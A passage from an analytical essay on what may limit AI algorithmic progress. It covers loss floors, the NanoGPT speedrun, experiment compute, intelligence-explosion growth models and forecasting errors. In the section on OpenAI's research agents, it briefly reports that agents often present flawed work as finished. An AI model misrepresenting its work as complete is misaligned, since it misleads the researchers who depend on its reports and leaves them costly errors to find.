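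The table adds the next step. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

| Irreducible loss E | Effective compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 0.4 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 80 times | 46 times |
| 0.7 | 4,200 times | impossible |

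Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, it would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69. A fourfold increase in effective compute in five months is fast but imaginable, while a 46-fold increase would be extraordinary.

Nobody knows which row applies, and the published losses aren't enough to determine it. Suppose OpenAI's effective compute grew 12-fold a year, or about 6,000-fold in the three and a half years after GPT-4. With α at 0.15, that growth implies an irreducible loss of about 0.70, and OpenAI's loss would already be close to it. Lu illustrates the law with an exponent of 0.063, which would put the irreducible loss at about 0.55 and leave plenty of room for improvement. Nobody could distinguish between the two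 exponents unless OpenAI published the compute behind each model, and even then the law might not hold that far.

Slower improvement in loss might not matter much to users. Pachocki writes that as models approach the loss floor, smaller gains in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He offers no proof, but the claim is plausible because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The model now usually solves the problem instead of almost always failing, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045. Most of the earlier, larger falls came from learning easier things, such as grammar and common phrases.

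Companies can also keep improving a model through reinforcement learning, which hardly affects the pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's worry that an agreed limit on this loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A natural limit on the loss would give them the same incentive.

The irreducible loss also doesn't stop researchers from reaching an existing level of performance with less computing. A company that could never get its loss below 0.76 could still look for ways to reach 0.76 with a tenth of the computing. The irreducible loss limits how good a base model can become at prediction, but we can infer little from it about how efficiently algorithms could reach lower levels of quality.

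### Using up the easy improvements

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers spent two years improving the same small model. Most of the gain came early, as shown by the following figures, which are calculated from totals in METR's July 2026 study of the contest.

| | May 2024 to January 2025 | January 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 to 18 | 19 to 82 |
| Training time | 45 to about 3.2 minutes | about 3.2 to 1.4 minutes |
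| Average cut per record | 14% | 1.3% |
| Halving time | 2 months | 12 months |
| Human work per 1% gain | about $200 | about $2,500 |

The halving time grew sixfold, even though the volunteers put in roughly twice as much work each month. On its own, this slowdown looks like a clear case of fishing out.

METR found that the early contributors mostly copied or adapted techniques that other researchers had published, while later contributors had to invent more of their own. An original change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as a copied one, which accounts for most of the rise from $200 to $2,500. The contributors had used up a backlog of known ideas, and any team that takes up a neglected problem can expect the same quick start.

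More surprisingly, the cost then stayed level while the training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. That puts β near zero in the growth equation of Bloom et al., which means that progress did not get harder as the technology advanced. One experienced contributor told METR that ideas were getting scarcer but his tools and intuition had improved, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

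METR doubts that this would last over a wider range, and the data are too rough to show a modest rise. Most of the estimates of working time come from an AI model that read the code and estimated how long each change had taken. Its estimates matched the contributors' own recollections poorly, and in one case it gave seven hours for a change that took forty. If β were 0.2, as for computer chips, the cost of a 1% gain would have risen only from $2,500 to about $2,900 while the speed doubled, which is too small a rise to detect in these data. If β were as high as for corn, the cost would have risen above $50,000, which METR would certainly have noticed.

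AI agents ran out of improvements much sooner than people did. METR measures this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same gain. Agents achieve more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. The horizon was zero for the two oldest models METR tested, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, the horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% gain, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

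The agents mostly adjusted settings, which the contest's maintainer called "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, many of them small changes to the same few numbers. The maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading text, which the model found by examining what slowed each training step.

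Fields probably run out of ideas more slowly than the speedrun suggests, because its rules fix the task, the chips and the target loss, all of which a company can change. Some discoveries from the speedrun are also useful outside it. Muon, the optimizer behind one of the methods on the LessWrong list, began there and is now widely used.

Pachocki expects that many algorithmic improvements are still to be found. He points out that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that researchers missed for years, and thinks AI could find many of them as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable for finding ideas, but less so for checking them, because testing an idea in AI usually requires training a model.

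### Computing for experiments

Testing an idea can be fast and cheap. A NanoGPT run takes two minutes, and the two contributors METR interviewed, who had set 25 records between them, had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The six records METR asked about in detail took an average of 24 hours of work each. If all 25 took that long, the contributors' work was worth about $90,000 at $150 an hour, and computing made up less than a tenth of the total cost.

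Testing an idea for the largest models can cost millions of dollars, and the results of small experiments can be misleading. Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing a training budget was wrong partly because his group derived it from small models. Gundlach and colleagues believe that the most valuable methods help only at large scale. If they are right, researchers need large experiments to find those methods, and a thousand extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

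Whether they would depends on how easily research work can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Let H be the amount of research work, by people or AI, and X the computing available for experiments, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally at first, the total research input is

(½ · H^ρ + ½ · X^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of H · X. The table shows what happens when a company gets much more research labor but no additional computing power for experiments.

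| How easily work replaces experiments | Total input with 10 times the work | With 100 times the work | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | none |

σ matters a great deal once AI can supply almost unlimited research work. If σ is below 1, progress soon depends on how fast a company can buy chips. If σ is above 1, a company could make much faster progress with the chips it already has, at least until ideas got harder to find.

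The speedrun suggests that experiments and judgement can partly substitute for each other, since people and agents reached their gains in very different ways. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes this high share to its own set-up, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips, and expects that better software would reduce the waste. But the agents were using experiments to make up for weaker judgement, while a company short of chips would want to use judgement to reduce the experiments it needs.

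OpenAI has published more evidence than any other company. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. More researchers were using coding agents by then, but OpenAI also had much more computing than in 2025, so the record doesn't show which caused the increase.

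The same report describes an accidental test of how scarce computing is. In August, new security rules restricted where staff could run OpenAI's Astra-class models. Within a week, the computing allotted to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, and researchers had reused about 85% of the freed computing for work on other models. If they had already had all the chips they could use, they would have left the freed ones idle.

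OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks as the models improved. Success varied greatly by type of work. The table includes two figures from the Russian technology site iXBT's article *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (2026).

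| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents are therefore good at watching experiments but much less reliable at setting them up, and people still choose most of the experiments to run. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on pretraining had developed ideas together with an agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often present work as finished when it contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

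Judgement matters here because a good researcher can get the same knowledge from fewer experiments. A team led from Princeton tested AI agents' judgement directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave the agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so more money would not have helped them. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

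OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If experiments were their only constraint, they would not have given up any computing, so σ is probably above zero. They were still less willing to give up computing than colleagues. Hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and three months is too short for a team to feel the loss of a long experiment.

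AI researchers need chips to run, just as experiments do. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, twice METR's rate of $150 an hour over an eight-hour day. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between agents and experiments, so it can't add AI researchers without limit even if σ is high.

### How to recognise each limit

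Dependence on scale would limit algorithmic progress if efficiency kept rising in ever larger training runs but barely rose in runs of a fixed size. Researchers could check by repeating Patel and Han's experiment every year at several sizes, up to the largest they can afford. A company that had to stop enlarging its runs, for lack of power or money, would provide a stricter test. If its algorithmic efficiency then stopped improving within a year or two, that would indicate that most of the earlier gains had depended on growth in computing.

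To test whether language models are approaching the irreducible loss, several companies would have to measure their models on the same new text and disclose their effective compute. The limit would be close if their losses levelled off near the same value despite further tenfold increases in effective compute. It would limit overall progress only if models with slightly lower losses also did no better at difficult tasks after the same reinforcement learning.

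Exhaustion would appear as a lasting rise in the work needed for each 1% gain. If β is 1, a 1% gain in the speedrun will cost about $5,000 by the time the record falls to 41 seconds, half its April 2026 level. A similar rise in several unrelated contests would be much stronger evidence, because a single contest can run out of improvements even if the field has not.

If a laboratory gained ten times as much capable research labour but had the same computing for experiments, and its research sped up by less than a factor of two, experiments would be the bottleneck. A company could learn much the same thing more cheaply by giving some teams extra chips and others extra AI agents for six months, then comparing how much each group improved its models.

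## How limits change long-run forecasts

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to assume that it will keep improving at its past rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on dozens of technologies by extending trends from earlier years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Their method uses only past prices, so it shows how well a forecaster can do without knowing anything about limits.

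### Extending a trend

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

- y(t) is the logarithm of the price in year t.
- μ (mu) is the drift, the average yearly change. It is negative if the price is falling.
- n(t) is a random shock, whose typical size is K.

If a shortage makes solar panels 20% dearer one year, this model expects the usual decline to resume from the higher price. An ordinary trend line would expect the price to drop back to the line. Because the shocks add up, forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. After τ (tau) years, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the price is

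K² · (τ + τ²/m),

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and it becomes the larger of the two when the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back.

The table gives the formula's results for solar panels (33 yearly changes, K = 0.15) and DNA sequencing (12 yearly changes, K = 0.83). Each result is the factor by which a forecast is typically too high or too low. About a third of forecasts would miss by more.

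| Years ahead | Solar panels | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 430 |

Sequencing prices had fallen by an average of more than 50% a year, compared with about 10% for solar panels. Across the collection, technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 test forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. After correcting for this, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

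Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than about 11 years ahead. Some technologies may have been approaching limits, but few records were long enough to show it. The test also makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that had not clearly improved over the whole period. A forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to leave out.

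Later DNA sequencing prices are a good check on their model. Extending their trend from the NHGRI price of $4,211 in April 2015 gives about $11 for May 2022. The actual price was more than $500, roughly 50 times as high. The typical error after seven years is 16-fold by the simple formula and nearly 40-fold with the correction, so this error was not much larger than the corrected estimate.

Some forecasters predict technological progress from total past production instead of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their forecasts are usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Switching between them therefore gives little protection against an unexpected slowdown.

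### When a technology does its own research

Progress can also become faster than the past trend predicts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Under the growth equation, g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β), whether such an explosion follows depends on how quickly research gets harder.

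Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the effective number of AI researchers a company can run is proportional to A, the level of the software. The research input R is then also proportional to A, so the growth rate g is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, the difficulty rises faster than the additional AI researchers can offset, and progress slows.

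The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good.

| λ | β | λ/β | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 16 days | 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 years | 8.9 years |

The first row comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Their co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of λ/β are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these ranges extend below 1, so the data for those areas are compatible with progress that fades.

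A λ of 1.4 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though larger groups usually duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues point out that computing grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, which likely explains the high value. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case λ/β would be lower if computing stopped growing. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the ratio. The count of researchers is also crude, since Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each area.

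The first row also requires the ninth doubling to take only 16 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies would have to make most of the later improvements without training a new model from scratch, for example by repeatedly updating the same one, and nobody knows how much progress is possible that way.

Some models add further conditions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses separate ratios for the returns from more efficient AI and from more capable AI, and growth keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the computing needed for experiments. If extra research work is a poor substitute for experiments, progress fizzles out even when λ/β looks high enough. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a boom driven by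 software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must.

### Adding a ceiling

Chan and colleagues accept that λ/β must eventually fall below 1, because there are limits to what any computer can do. The effect on a forecast depends on how far away those limits are. Suppose AI software can improve 100,000-fold before it reaches a ceiling. If it improves sixfold a year, it reaches the ceiling in ln 100,000 / ln 6, or about 6.4 years. If it improves 36-fold a year, which is double the logarithmic pace, it takes about 3.2 years.

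The table compares this with a lower ceiling and with the 10¹³-fold midpoint that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill guessed for software. The last column uses the accelerating case, where λ/β is 1.4.

| Room for improvement | Sixfold a year | 36-fold a year | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 years | 16 months |
| 100,000-fold | 6.4 years | 3.2 years | 19 months |
| 10¹³-fold | 16.7 years | 8.4 years | 19 months |

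The last column hardly changes because each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, and an endless series of such doublings would finish in 19 months. No real company could progress that fast, so the formula must fail before then. The formula still shows that when progress accelerates, a higher ceiling makes the boom much larger without making it last much longer.

Progress would probably slow before it reached the ceiling, but if the ceiling were distant, the slowdown would come late. If the software could improve 100,000-fold and followed a logistic curve, it would improve 10,000-fold before its growth rate had fallen by a tenth. A ceiling would have to be much closer to prevent a boom rather than just shorten it. If only a fivefold improvement were possible, for example, progress at sixfold a year would stop within 11 months.

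### If computing grows more slowly

Limits on money, power or chip production could slow AI long before software reaches a ceiling. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how long a slowdown in computing growth would delay AI that can complete long tasks. They assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, at a pace that depends on the computing available for those experiments, which rules out a boom driven by software alone.

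Between 2019 and 2025, the length of tasks AI could complete on METR's tests and the computing used by AI companies both grew at steady exponential rates. Under the model's assumptions, the growth rate of task length is therefore proportional to that of computing. If task length doubles every seven months, it takes 4.3 years to go from one-hour tasks to tasks that occupy a person for a working month, or about 167 hours. If computing grows at half its old exponential rate, task length doubles every 14 months and the same advance takes 8.6 years.

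Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. They forecast that this slowdown will delay AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability by four years, from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more reliable AI would arrive later even without the slowdown, so more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown begins.

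Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changes little. If computing grew half as fast, growth in task length would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The researchers also compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family used much the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute roughly as the forecasting model requires, but gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The comparison covers only two families, which is limited evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

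These forecast dates are already outdated. Chan and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace lasted, AI could complete tasks of several months by mid-2028. METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between compute growth and progress. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, which would fit the model better. The projected delays are best read as an estimate of what happens if AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips.

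### Why better algorithms may have to wait

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. They express this threshold as how much extra research each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make possible. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is about a month of progress.

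The calculation multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so this is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
2. **The extra research effort from each point on the index.** This is the unknown.
3. **The points gained from better algorithms.** Raising effective compute 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points.

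The gain per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate it roughly, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, and AI had given them no benefit in February 2025, the gain would be only 9% per point.

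This suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the margin is small. The 15% threshold uses an estimate of algorithmic progress that mostly predates reasoning models. If algorithms improve sixfold a year while research effort still triples, the threshold drops to about 9%, almost equal to the estimated gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimated gain is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think each new point now adds more to research than earlier ones did.

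A larger problem is that some algorithms may be useful only in bigger training runs, as the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is model capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because the extra compute makes more of the earlier algorithmic discoveries usable. Under these assumptions, a million AI researchers could produce a large stock of excellent algorithms that nobody could use until more chips arrived.

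There is good reason to doubt that the real world is so strict. Companies have had more computing power each year, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university laboratories already do. AI researchers could then keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips, although past data can't show how fast.

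Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. For instance, if the programs that run on AI chips achieve 50% of their possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. A laboratory could progress rapidly for a few months and then return to its earlier pace once it had made those gains.

### Benchmarks and real work

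Progress on tests may also be a poor predictor of when AI will do people's jobs. Naam compared forecasts with data on real tasks inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, AI could complete tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Predictions from benchmark scores were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, was more than 100 times too high.

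The forecasters had expected some of this gap. METR measures its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and had pointed out that someone who already knows the project might need only a tenth as long. That could explain a tenfold difference, leaving a three- to fourfold gap unexplained. The AI Futures Project had also warned that times on benchmarks could differ greatly from times in real work, and has since updated its forecasts. METR has been working on more realistic tests.

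A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing its shape. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 15 months if task length doubled every three months, or nearly three years if it doubled every seven months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for such a gap. But if the gap keeps widening, as he found in OpenAI's data, no fixed delay can correct the forecasts.

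Cunningham and colleagues describe how both sides could be partly right. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but improve much more slowly at messier work. Progress in AI research would then accelerate while the effect on the economy remained modest. But a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would soon help with the messier work too.

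### The slowest step

In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) imagines AI becoming infinitely productive at half the tasks in a research project. If each half used to take a year, the project now takes one year instead of two, so the pace only doubles. Jones and a colleague found evidence that science and invention work roughly like this, and that the weakest part of a project matters much more than the strongest.

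Computers are a historical example of such limits. Over fifty years, the number of calculations a dollar can buy rose by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while the productivity of the whole economy roughly tripled. Statistical software can do in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime, but economists still struggle to answer most of their questions because they also need good data and theories.

This argument especially affects forecasts for medicine. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years or decades sooner. Fitting thirty years of medical progress into three would take a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if the steps AI can't accelerate take less than a tenth of the present time. Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop, including the industry average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. Finding the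 molecule instantly would cut the total to 10.5 years, making development 1.4 times as fast. If trials and approval also took half as long, the total would be 5.25 years, or 2.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would leave 18 months for everything, which is less than the two-year follow-up some trials need.

Long trials delay the first new drugs more than they limit the number that follow, because companies can test many drugs at once. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and companies found the money and patients to test them, approvals could rise tenfold after about a decade. This would not work where researchers have to learn from one trial before they can design the next drug. Jones expects AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, to help drug designers but not to make them discover cancer drugs ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps remain.

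The slowest step can also change. If AI can do half of the work, it can at most double the speed. If it can do three-quarters, the limit is fourfold, and at seven-eighths it is eightfold. Forecasts that treat today's bottleneck as permanent will therefore underestimate progress if AI keeps taking over more tasks. AI research has few steps that must happen outside a computer, so its bottlenecks may be removed sooner than those in medicine.

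### Dates for quantum code-breaking

The date when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 also shifts by many years with small changes in assumptions. The table starts in December 2026 with a machine that has 98 good qubits and needs 100,000.

| Assumptions | Machine large enough |
|---|---|
| Qubits double every year, and the requirement stays the same | late 2036 |
| Qubits double every year, and the requirement halves every year | late 2031 |
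| Qubits double every year, and the requirement halves every year but stops at 10,000 | mid-2033 |
| Qubits double every two years, and the requirement halves every year but stops at 10,000 | early 2040 |
| One module holds at most 5,000 qubits, nobody can link modules, and the requirement stops at 10,000 | never |

A floor under the requirement delays code-breaking by less than two years if machines grow quickly. Slower growth delays it by almost seven more. A ceiling on machine size has little effect if it is above the requirement, but prevents code-breaking altogether if it is below. The last row is therefore very sensitive to both the ceiling and the requirement. If theorists reduced the requirement to 4,000 qubits, the same 5,000-qubit module would be large enough.

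These dates cover only the number of qubits. To break a key, the machine also needs low enough error rates, reliable magic states, a fast decoder and, in some designs, links between modules, all working together. If the qubit count and these four other requirements each had an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2033, the chance of all five being ready would be about 33%. The chances are probably not independent, since a rich and capable company is likely to make progress on all of them, so the true figure would be higher. It could still be well below the 80% that a forecaster would give after looking at any one requirement alone.
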